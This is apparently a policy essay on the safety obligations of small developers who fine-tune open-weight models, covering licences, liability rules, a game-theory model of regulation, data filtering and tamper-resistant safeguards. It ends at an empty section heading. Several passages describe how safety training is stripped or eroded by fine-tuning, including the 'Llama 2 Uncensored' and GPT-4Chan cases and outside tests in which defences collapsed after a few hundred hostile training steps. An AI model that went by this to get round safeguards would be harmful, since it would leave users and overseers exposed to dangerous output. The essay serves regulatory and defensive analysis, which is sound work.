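# Safety obligations for small developers who fine-tune open-weight models

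## What fine-tuning an open-weight model involves and who does it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are among the best-known families. People usually change such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data they choose, such as a hospital's discharge letters or one illustrator's drawings. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety behaviour the original developer built in, and the person doing it may not notice. Many of these people are hobbyists or work in very small firms.

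People disagree about who should be responsible for keeping a modified model safe. Some say the person who modifies it, and others say the developer who trained and released the original. Some would place the duty on the websites that host models and the services that train them for customers. Others hold that small developers should have no special safety duty, only the liability for harm that everyone already has.

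### Weights, safety training and adapters

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a short program for combining them. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. The original developer sets the weights by training the model on trillions of tokens of text. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the developer adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting model will continue harmful text, such as a recipe for explosives, as readily as harmless text.

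Safety training comes afterwards. The original developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or grades its answers and adjusts the weights to make higher-graded answers more likely, until the model refuses harmful requests and otherwise behaves acceptably. Safety training adjusts the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, so the developer has no separate safety component to lock, and anyone who trains the model further can adjust those weights again.

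Developers publish weights more readily than training data, so "open-weight" is usually a better name than "open source". Hugging Face is the largest model hub (a website that hosts models for others to download). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of its downloads going to models whose training data was open to inspection fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

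Fine-tuning repeats the original training procedure on a much smaller scale. Full fine-tuning updates all eight billion weights, and the computer has to hold several extra numbers in memory for each one. Training an adapter avoids most of that. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The weights are stored in large grids, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size in an 8-billion-parameter model, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The finished adapter is a file of tens or hundreds of megabytes that its maker can email to a colleague or load on top of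 any copy of the original model.

The fine-tuner needs no special hardware. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for university researchers, describes the process on Together AI, a cloud service. The user uploads a dataset, starts the job from a web page or the command line, and downloads an adapter file that can run on their own machines.

### A four-person company

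A four-person company might sell an office assistant that tells employees of its client firms how to book leave or claim a train fare. To build it, the company downloads an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model and fine-tunes it with three passes over 10 million tokens of past correspondence, perhaps 40,000 emails. Models of this size are a common choice. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with 7 to 9 billion parameters accounted for a third of all downloads.

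Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* bases the charge on the number of tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, plus any tokens used for checking progress. Leaving the checks aside, that makes 30 million tokens here. *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*, from the price tracker CostBench, put the rate at the end of May 2026 at $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters, so the job would cost $14.40. Updating every weight instead would cost $1.20 per million, or $36. Tinker, a rival service, is slightly cheaper. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B from 17 July 2026, or $13.20 for this job, and estimates that for small models this is still two to four times the price of the computing time alone.

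The company will have spent far more on sorting the emails than on training. But training is so cheap that any safety check that takes a person even half a day costs many times as much as the change it is meant to check.

Some months later, a client asks whether the assistant could also read job applications and rank the applicants. The company can do this with the same weights and new instructions, without further training, though the stakes for the applicants are quite different from those of the original use.

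### From the original developer to the user

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model, from individuals to large corporations. If the four-person company rents its training from a cloud service, its chain has six links. The EU AI Act has its own names for some of these roles.

| Party | Can see | Can control |
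|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own training data and safety tests; download totals | What it releases, when, and under which licence |
| Model hub | Uploaded files, their descriptions, the parent model if the uploader names it | Whether to host a model, and on what conditions |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer's training data and the resulting adapter | Which jobs it accepts |
| Small fine-tuner | Its own data, the changed model, whatever the original developer has published | The data, the training, the testing, the terms of sale |
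| Client firm | The answers, and what its staff do with them | The task it gives the model, and how far it relies on the output |
| Employee or job applicant | An answer or a decision, perhaps without knowing that a model had a part in it | Very little |

The original developer has the most money and knowledge of anyone in this chain, but once it releases the weights, it is the least able to see what happens to the model. A company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune through its own service can detect a harmful training job and withdraw the resulting model. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, a developer that has published the weights can do neither. Its licence is a weak substitute for these controls. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face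 and compared models with their parents. The licence had changed in about 15% of the pairs, mostly towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the terms too. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, the uploader had most often replaced it with a permissive one that lacked these conditions.

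A small fine-tuner knows its own data and can test the changed model as much as it likes, but, as Williams and colleagues observe, it may lack the information about the underlying model that it would need to find and reduce the risks. It gets a model card, a page of documentation that the uploader writes. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average roughly twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Any safety results on the parent's card describe the model before fine-tuning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard notice to that effect, which would require anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes a model to replace the safety documentation with new tests.

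The chain can also be much longer. In Laufer and colleagues' data, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and a few lineages on the hub ran to nearly forty generations. So a small fine-tuner may be building on the work of another small fine-tuner it has never heard of. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a similar problem for organisations that load publicly released fine-tuned models without the original training recipe or the budget to repeat the safety training.

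Other parties repackage models without further training, chiefly by quantising them, or rounding the weights so that the models run on smaller machines. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. Hugging Face is the main channel for open models, though Lambert and Brand note that other platforms, such as ModelScope, can also have meaningful traffic. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) identified Hugging Face as a possible "chokepoint" for AI policy.

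### How many derivative models there are, and who makes them

Hugging Face hosted just over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 on 28 February 2026. By 23 November 2026 there were 3,265,679, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing which models descend from which. Of those, 441,895 were tagged for text generation. Between the two 2026 dates, the hub grew by about 2,200 models a day.

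The number of fine-tunes among them is harder to determine because the hub depends on uploaders to name the parent model. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 recorded fine-tuning links and warned that many related models have no recorded link, so the figure is a minimum. More recent counts are by model family. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. It puts Qwen at 2.6 times Meta's total, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Users added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year.

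These counts depend on how "derivative" is defined. Alibaba puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, according to a company statement reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Most of these counts include quantised copies, which raise fewer safety questions than retrained models. Lambert and Brand count a model only if its uploader named a parent on their list of tracked models and it has more than five downloads, and they exclude copies repackaged for home computers. Even under these stricter rules, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026.

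*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that there are hundreds of thousands of adapters alone. To study reusing the adapters made for one popular model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the paper discarded those with no licence information, an unsuitable format or task, or broken weights, which left 958.

Most uploaded models are hardly used. Hugging Face reports that about half the models on its hub have fewer than 200 downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, 2,875 models in total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In Wu and colleagues' data, only 66,909 (7%) of the 967,002 models that were at least six months old and large enough to contain real weights had received two or more "likes" from other users. A safety duty that applied to every upload would therefore fall mainly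 on models that almost nobody runs.

The best evidence on who makes fine-tuned models concerns downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of users with no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Their categories are companies, individual users, online communities, universities and non-profits, so a four-person firm is grouped with Google. The hub's public figures also miss any business that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and serves it to clients without uploading the result. The company with the office assistant would not appear in any of the counts above, and there is no good estimate of how many firms like it exist.

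### Proportionality and the cheapest cost avoider

Proportionality is the principle that a duty should be no heavier than the risk and circumstances justify. Lawmakers apply it in two main ways. The first is to scale a duty by the size of the firm, giving small firms shorter forms, lower fees, more time or a full exemption. They do this because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a $5,000 audit that is negligible for Google is a serious expense for a four-person firm. Williams and colleagues list this disproportionate burden among the reasons for caution about regulating downstream developers directly. The second is to scale a duty by risk, so that it depends on how much harm the model could do, regardless of who made it.

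For the office assistant, both approaches recommend a light duty as long as the questions are about leave and train fares. They differ once the client starts using it to rank job applicants. The company still has four people, so a rule based on size leaves its duty unchanged, while a rule based on risk raises it, because a biased ranking can lose somebody a job however few people work for the supplier. Size is also a poor guide to how widely a model is used, since copying one costs almost nothing and one person's adapter can end up on a great many machines. Size does track the ability to pay for tests and lawyers fairly well, which is a reason for lighter paperwork even where it doesn't justify a lower standard.

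Neither form of proportionality determines which party in the chain should carry the duty. To decide that, lawyers and economists often use an idea from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should aim to keep down the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. It can often do so by placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose that wrong answers from the assistant will cost client firms $10,000 a year. The company could prevent them with $500 of testing, and the clients could catch them with $3,000 of staff time. If the law makes the company pay for the damage, it has good reason to spend the $500. If no one could prevent the errors for less than $10,000, it would be cheaper to accept them.

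In a later article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi restated the test as who is best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. With a fine-tuned model, those abilities often belong to different parties. The company has read the emails and knows what the assistant is for, but it may not know how to test a language model. The original developer knows how to test one but has never seen the emails. If it can make the safety training harder to undo, however, it does that work once and every model built on its own stands to benefit.

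## The case for placing the duty on whoever changes the model

The simplest rule would make whoever changes a model responsible for the changed version. The four-person company chose the emails, ran the training and sold the assistant. If the assistant gives dangerous advice that the original model would have refused, the company would be responsible. Some supporters of this rule want much tighter regulation of open-weight models, while others want governments to leave the developers of these models alone.

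### Control, knowledge and profit

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the free website-building software Drupal, argues that when AI causes harm, "responsibility should fall on those who controlled the relevant choices". One company makes most of those choices for a closed model, but several parties share them when the weights are open, and Buytaert would divide the responsibility in the same way. He compares this to Drupal, where someone who uses the software to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the website and the Drupal project is not. The project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws in its code, because it makes that decision.

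Buytaert strongly favours open weights, and he holds model creators responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what a system may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He mentions teams that fine-tune models but assigns them no separate duty. His principle still covers them, since a fine-tuner chooses the data and decides whether to release the result. The company with the office assistant is also a product builder, so it would have both sets of duties. A hobbyist who uploads an adapter and sells nothing controls only the change to the weights and the decision to publish it, which suggests a narrower duty.

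The fine-tuner also knows what the model is being adapted for. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that the same model might write a humorous birthday poem or give mental health advice, and that the second use calls for far more scrutiny. Nobody further up the chain can tell which use a stranger has in mind, but the four-person company knows what it built its assistant for and hears directly from the client who wants to rank job applicants.

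Only the fine-tuner can test the finished model before anyone else has a copy, because the model does not exist until the fine-tuner has made it. With some 200 new Qwen derivatives appearing every day, Alibaba could not test each one before release. A model hub or a client can run tests only later. Hacker and Holweg would therefore have the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks, and whoever adapts it test the result in the setting where people will use it.

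A company that earns income from a modified model can include the cost of testing in its price, and it seems fair that it should pay for the risks its product creates. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, take a similar position in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They expect that in most cases the company bringing a product to users will be responsible for any harm, and they would protect open developers from liability for what others do with their models. That protection could also cover a small fine-tuner who publishes weights without selling a product.

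The argument from profit doesn't apply to most hobbyists. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image models and publish them. Seventeen made models as a hobby alongside other full-time jobs, and the other two were freelancers who built models on commission. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that giving a model away doesn't change the duty of care. Choi likens the opposite view to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits over harm they caused.

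### The case against exemptions

David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to be liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of their models as well as for intended uses. *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) focuses mainly on the companies that publish powerful weights, but two of its examples are models that other people modified. Meta released Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, but others stripped out its safety features and posted the result on Hugging Face as "Llama 2 Uncensored". One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got answers, not all of them coherent, to a question about making a bomb from household materials. In the other example, a YouTuber fine-tuned a model, GPT-4Chan, to write hate speech. Users downloaded it more than 1,500 times before Hugging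 Face removed it, and copies remained available elsewhere.

Harris notes that the original developer can do little about a model like these once someone has released it. A law that exempted individuals and very small firms would have exempted the maker of GPT-4Chan. But GPT-4Chan's maker set out to produce hate speech, and the makers of Llama 2 Uncensored removed the safeguards on purpose, so we can learn little from either case about a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while training it to answer questions about train fares.

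An exemption based on size might also shift risky work to exempt developers. A large company that had to test its own fine-tuned models could hire an exempt freelancer instead, and two people interviewed by Kang and colleagues already take such commissions. The model would reach the same users and could do the same harm, but nobody would have to test it. This prediction is based on incentives, and Harris offers no example of a firm doing it. Lawmakers can also prevent the most obvious form of this. The EU AI Act counts a company as a provider if it has a model developed for it and supplies the model under its own name, so hiring a freelancer does not by itself remove the duty. That definition wouldn't help if the small firm sold the risky model directly.

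People who oppose exemptions can still support different rules for different models. Harris supports "regulation tiers or thresholds" and suggests several criteria, any one of which could put a model in the higher tier. They include a training cost above $100,000, more than 10 billion parameters, and the ability to produce highly realistic images, audio or video. The office assistant, with 8 billion parameters and a $14.40 training bill, would stay in the lower tier unless the regulator also counted what the original developer had spent. A hobbyist's adapter for photorealistic portraits could fall in the higher tier. None of the criteria concerns the size of the firm, so Harris's tiers depend on risk instead.

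Similarly, Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open-source developers should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else, with a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial scientific research that satisfies specific conditions. A hobbyist making anime characters and the four-person company would probably not qualify.

### How licences assign responsibility

Meta, for example, already divides responsibility this way in its licences. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* provides the model "as is" and makes the user "solely responsible" for judging whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute. The Llama 3.2 licence, which covers some of Meta's smaller models, contains the same terms. It also gives fine-tuners ownership of their modifications and requires them to indemnify Meta (cover its costs) if a third party sues over their use of the model.

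According to Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content?*, many commercial suppliers of closed models will cover customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the model's output, usually only if the customer keeps the built-in filters on. Open-weight licences, by contrast, "typically disclaim everything", the law firm writes.

Under NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement, a user who disables a safety guardrail in the model, or makes it less effective, loses all rights unless they add a substantially similar guardrail suited to their use. The clause does not mention intent. If a court counted safety training as a guardrail, a company could lose its licence because fine-tuning on harmless emails had weakened the model's refusals, and it might not know that this had happened. NVIDIA (2026) has since issued a separate agreement for open models, so the clause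 may not apply to its newer releases.

These terms show where developers would like responsibility to fall, which is weak evidence of where it should. A licence binds only the people who accept it, and a job applicant whom the assistant wrongly ranks last never agreed to Meta's terms. A regulator can also impose duties on Meta regardless of its licence.

European law may even leave the duty with the original provider when a change is small. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the European Commission's guidelines do not say who must keep a model compliant after a modification too small to make the modifier a provider. The law firm infers that the duty usually stays with the original provider. It advises providers to protect themselves by contract, for instance by requiring customers to report their modifications, allow audits and pay any resulting fines. But a developer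 that adds such terms to an open licence may lose the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, which require that users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, subject only to limited safety restrictions. An open-source developer can therefore easily disclaim responsibility for modified models but has much less room to require information about them.

### What the fine-tuner doesn't know

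The argument from control depends on the assumption that the person making the change understands what it does. A small fine-tuner has the weights, but usually lacks the original training data, the harmful requests that the developer used in safety training, and the detailed results of its safety tests. Ramaswamy and Perault raise this problem for transparency laws, because people who build on someone else's model may not have the information they are required to disclose. They would usually place the duty to disclose on whoever did the original large-scale training. Under their approach, the company that builds the product would answer for harm while another company held much of the information needed to prevent it.

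Seven of the 19 model makers Kang and colleagues interviewed objected to strict platform rules and doubted that they could confidently call their own models safe. They didn't know how responsibility was divided among the base model, their own changes and the people who would use the result. For safety checks they relied on tips from other hobbyists and their own rules of thumb. One ran a few chosen prompts through several models and built on the one that seemed safest. Another accepted responsibility for building a model "in a safe and ethical way" but held users responsible for what they did with it.

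Twelve of the 19 wanted platforms to ban models capable of serious harm, and stressed that model makers share responsibility for keeping the platforms safe. They had difficulty knowing what a safe model required and how to show that they had made one. We can't tell from 19 makers of image models how common that difficulty is, and a firm selling office software might have more or less technical skill than they do.

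Small developers need skill as well as information. A small firm could download a set of harmful test requests and still not know whether a score of 6% is good, or whether the test is relevant to its product. Hacker and Holweg concede that their full programme of testing and documentation could be "prohibitive for smaller entities". Buytaert says that responsibility should follow "meaningful control", which leaves room for this objection. A developer who weakens a model's refusals without knowing that fine-tuning can do so had little control over the loss, even though they caused it.

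### Limiting the duty to the change

Defenders of the rule can reply that fine-tuners could be responsible only for the effects of their changes, not for the whole model. Hacker and Holweg describe how to identify those effects by running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modification must be the cause, and only the person who made it is liable. If the original does produce it, its developer is liable. Where both contribute, an injured person may be able to claim the full amount from either. Small firms would get a lighter process, built on document templates, established codes of conduct and a structured review of who the product might affect, but their liability for harm would stay the same.

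This comparison is easier with open weights than with a closed model because the fine-tuner already has the original and doesn't need its training data. Suppose the four-person company sends 200 harmful requests to each version. The original complies with 4, a harmful-compliance rate of 2%, and the fine-tuned version complies with 30, or 15%. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, and a developer with no background in AI safety could see that something had gone wrong.

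Rarer failures are harder to catch. If fine-tuning raised the rate at which the model carries out harmful requests from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, a test of 200 such requests would still show no failures about 37% of the time. The company also has to test for the right thing. Requests for bomb recipes don't show whether the assistant ranks applicants fairly. To test that, the company would need pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name.

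The comparison can also be unfair. Two original models might both refuse every harmful request in the test, but after the same harmless fine-tuning, one might still refuse them all while the other carries out a third of them. Hacker and Holweg's test would make the second model's fine-tuner solely liable because the original passed, even though both fine-tuners did the same thing and the second model's developer had built safety behaviour that was easily weakened.

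How fair the limited duty is therefore depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether fine-tuners can foresee the loss of safety. Williams and colleagues note that people who modify models can raise risks without meaning to, and Hacker and Holweg cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues titled *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* So researchers have known about the problem for years, but a four-person company has less reason to know about it unless the model card or the fine-tuning service warns it. If ordinary business data weakens refusals in most models, a short warning would make the loss foreseeable, and a company that ignored it would have little excuse. If the loss comes and goes between nearly identical training runs, a company that had been warned would know to test its model but could not predict the result.

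Another question is whether a small firm can detect a loss of safety behaviour with the tools and staff it has. Researchers could test this by giving a few dozen such firms a mixture of fine-tuned models, some with their safety behaviour intact and some without, and counting how many of the damaged ones they catch. If the firms caught most of them in an afternoon, the objection based on limited information would be much weaker. If they missed most of them, a duty to test would add paperwork but do little for safety, and the case for placing more of the burden on the original developer would be stronger.

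## The case for placing the duty on the original developer

If a four-person company can't reliably tell when fine-tuning has damaged a model, lawmakers could require more of the company that originally trained it. There are few original developers, and the largest have the money and specialists to do safety research once for all the models built on theirs. A regulator could also check a dozen large firms more easily than tens of thousands of hobbyists, many of whom publish under a username.

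### Regulating fine-tuners, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three policies. A government could regulate the people who modify models, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness.

Regulating fine-tuners would let an authority act directly against whoever made a dangerous model. Even with a light duty, such as registration, officials would learn more about who is modifying which models. But the law would cover a huge and varied group. Some would leave the market because of the cost, and others would ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or expected nobody to check. Williams and colleagues also worry about the quality of the safety work, some of which needs scarce experts. One example is writing a safety case,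 which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. If thousands of firms needed one, there might be too few experts to write them and too few officials to read them properly.

Regulating original developers keeps the law narrow and builds on precautions that several of them already take. However, it may leave the authority with no power over a fine-tuner who makes a dangerous model anyway. A large developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. And a developer that is responsible for other people's modifications has a reason to prevent them. The surest way to do that is to stop publishing its weights, which would hurt the small firms the policy was meant to spare.

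Tort law can deal with harms that no rule-maker anticipated, and it costs developers little until someone is hurt. But the injured person has to prove carelessness while knowing far less about the model than its developer does, and courts develop the law slowly. Governments can issue guidance quickly and use it to try out a rule before making it compulsory, but fine-tuners with few resources may not follow it.

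Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now, and that any law on original developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. They expect such rules for developers to be necessary. They say rules for fine-tuners may also be justified, particularly if modified models still cause enough harm despite these measures, but that the rules should cover a fine-tuner only under two conditions. First, the modification must have raised a risk to an unacceptable level or created a new unacceptable risk, or be likely enough to have done so. Second, adding a duty on the fine-tuner to the developer's must meaningfully reduce that risk.

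They also sketch how a regulator might apply these conditions. Fine-tuners would come into scope only if they had modified a model that the law already regulated. They would also need to have significantly altered its safeguards, knowingly or on purpose, or have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason might be a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of computing power. Those in scope would register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

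The company with the office assistant would almost certainly be out of scope, since its model is small and it weakened the refusals by accident. This seems right for a company that had no way of knowing. But the word "knowingly" gives companies a reason not to test. A company that tests its assistant and finds a harmful-compliance rate of 15% knows that it has altered the safeguards, while one that never tests can say it didn't know. A clear warning on the model card would remove that excuse.

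The paper is weaker support for regulating original developers than its conclusion suggests, because Williams and colleagues assume from the start that governments will regulate them and ask what else governments should do. They also found few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm. Their comparisons with other industries give mixed support. American makers of food additives must give manufacturers directions for safe use, much as a model developer might state how much fine-tuning its safeguards can withstand. In aviation, though, a company that modifies a certified aircraft must get a certificate for the change.

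### When only the fine-tuner has to meet a standard

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that regulating only the fine-tuner can make products less safe. A government might prefer such a rule because the fine-tuner is closest to the final use.

In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm adapts it. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both of them, and the two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to a safety level b, and the specialist raises it to a final level s. In the simplest version, revenue equals s, because customers pay more for a safer product. The developer's safety work costs b² and the specialist's costs (s − b)², so each improvement costs more than the last. If the developer's share of the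 revenue is d, the profits are:

- Developer: d × s − b²
- Specialist: (1 − d) × s − (s − b)²

Either firm can walk away, and then both get nothing.

If the developer and the specialist split revenue evenly and face no regulation, each raises safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Any further improvement would cost a firm more than its half of the extra revenue. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, slightly below that total. The developer can then stop spending on safety. The specialist has to supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market, and it stays because it can still make a tiny profit. The developer earns more than before, and the product is a little less safe. A minimum of 0.38 lowers safety further, because the specialist then stops at 0.38.

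The table gives the results of these formulas for several rules, with the revenue always split evenly.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
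| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the paper's example, the firms can agree on a new revenue split once they know about the 0.49 rule. The developer's share rises to about 88%, and final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version of the game, whenever both firms receive some of the revenue, some minimum imposed on the specialist alone lowers safety. Only weak rules have this effect. A strict rule on the specialist alone doubles safety in the table but eliminates the specialist's profit. Setting a minimum for both firms achieves the same safety and leaves both better off than with no regulation, because neither has to worry that the other will cut back.

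Some of the paper's assumptions fit open-weight models badly. Meta gets no direct share of the revenue when a four-person company sells an assistant built on Llama. In the paper's formulas, a developer with no share spends nothing on safety whatever rule applies to the specialist, so a weak rule can't reduce the developer's effort. It could still do so if the developer profits indirectly, for instance by selling cloud computing to the same firms. The paper also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, whereas a small fine-tuner may remove it by accident. The paper gives lawmakers a good reason not to set a weak standard for fine-tuners and do nothing else, but it can't be used to estimate how much safety would be lost if they did.

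### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Putting the duty on original developers makes sense only if they can do something useful before they release the weights. Many of the precautions that Williams and colleagues list, such as vetting customers or blocking certain training jobs, are impractical once anyone can download the model. The remaining precautions mostly involve work on the model itself and the information that comes with it.

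One option is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological weapons. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents. In one version, the researchers removed everything flagged, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents so that fewer harmless ones were removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

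The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing material. The filtering withstood 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

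Another of the researchers' experiments matters more for small fine-tuners. In it, they fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopaedia text. The filtered models were unaffected, but the fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard added after the main training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it encounters harmful material.

Only the original developer can filter the training data, because filtering has to happen before the main training. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that comes to less than $9,000, which is trivial next to the cost of training a leading model. The original developer is therefore a clear example of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

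Filtering has limits, however. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a document. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that the method works for precise knowledge, such as laboratory techniques, but does little for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Filtering would therefore not stop the office assistant from losing its refusals, though in some areas it would limit the dangerous information the assistant could provide afterward.

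The experiment also used small models that lagged behind other open models of their size, and the method may not always transfer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that filtering was ineffective in tests on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They think the details of filtering, which developers rarely publish, may matter a great deal. They also say it's unclear how well filtering can limit skills with both good and bad uses, such as hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

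AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot reduced the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the simulated environments in which the model practised tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model had scored 33%.

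Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement in hacking ability over its previous model, but the model it released was still far better at hacking than the previous one. The scores measure the model as Moonshot built it, so they don't show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning could restore. Even so, Moonshot accepted a lower score on a skill that customers may want, although no law like the ones discussed here required it to.

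### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Developers can also try to make safety behaviour harder to undo, using what researchers call tamper-resistant safeguards. Some methods simulate hostile fine-tuning during safety training so the model learns to withstand it. Others disrupt the internal patterns a model uses to produce harmful answers.

Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but results are much worse when other researchers do the testing. Casper and colleagues report that the best result in outside tests was resistance to only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that the more durable methods tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. *A Few Steps Further: Why Defenses Against Malicious Finetuning Erode Under Continued Training* (2026) tests six such defences from a list of fifteen and finds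 that they erode as training continues. An earlier study it discusses examined two of them and found that small changes in the test, including a different random starting point, could overturn the original conclusions.

If the company trained its office assistant with the same number of tokens per step as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, its 30 million tokens would amount to about 1,000 steps. Training on emails about train fares isn't an attack and may do less damage per step. But an ordinary business job can easily last longer than the several hundred steps of hostile training that have defeated the best of these safeguards.

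Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious. That is a weak obstacle to a determined attacker, but it may be enough to prevent many accidents, since a small firm isn't trying to remove the safeguards. A law could therefore require original developers to show that their safeguards survive a typical harmless fine-tuning job, which is more realistic than requiring resistance to every attack.

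### Tests and data that come with the weights

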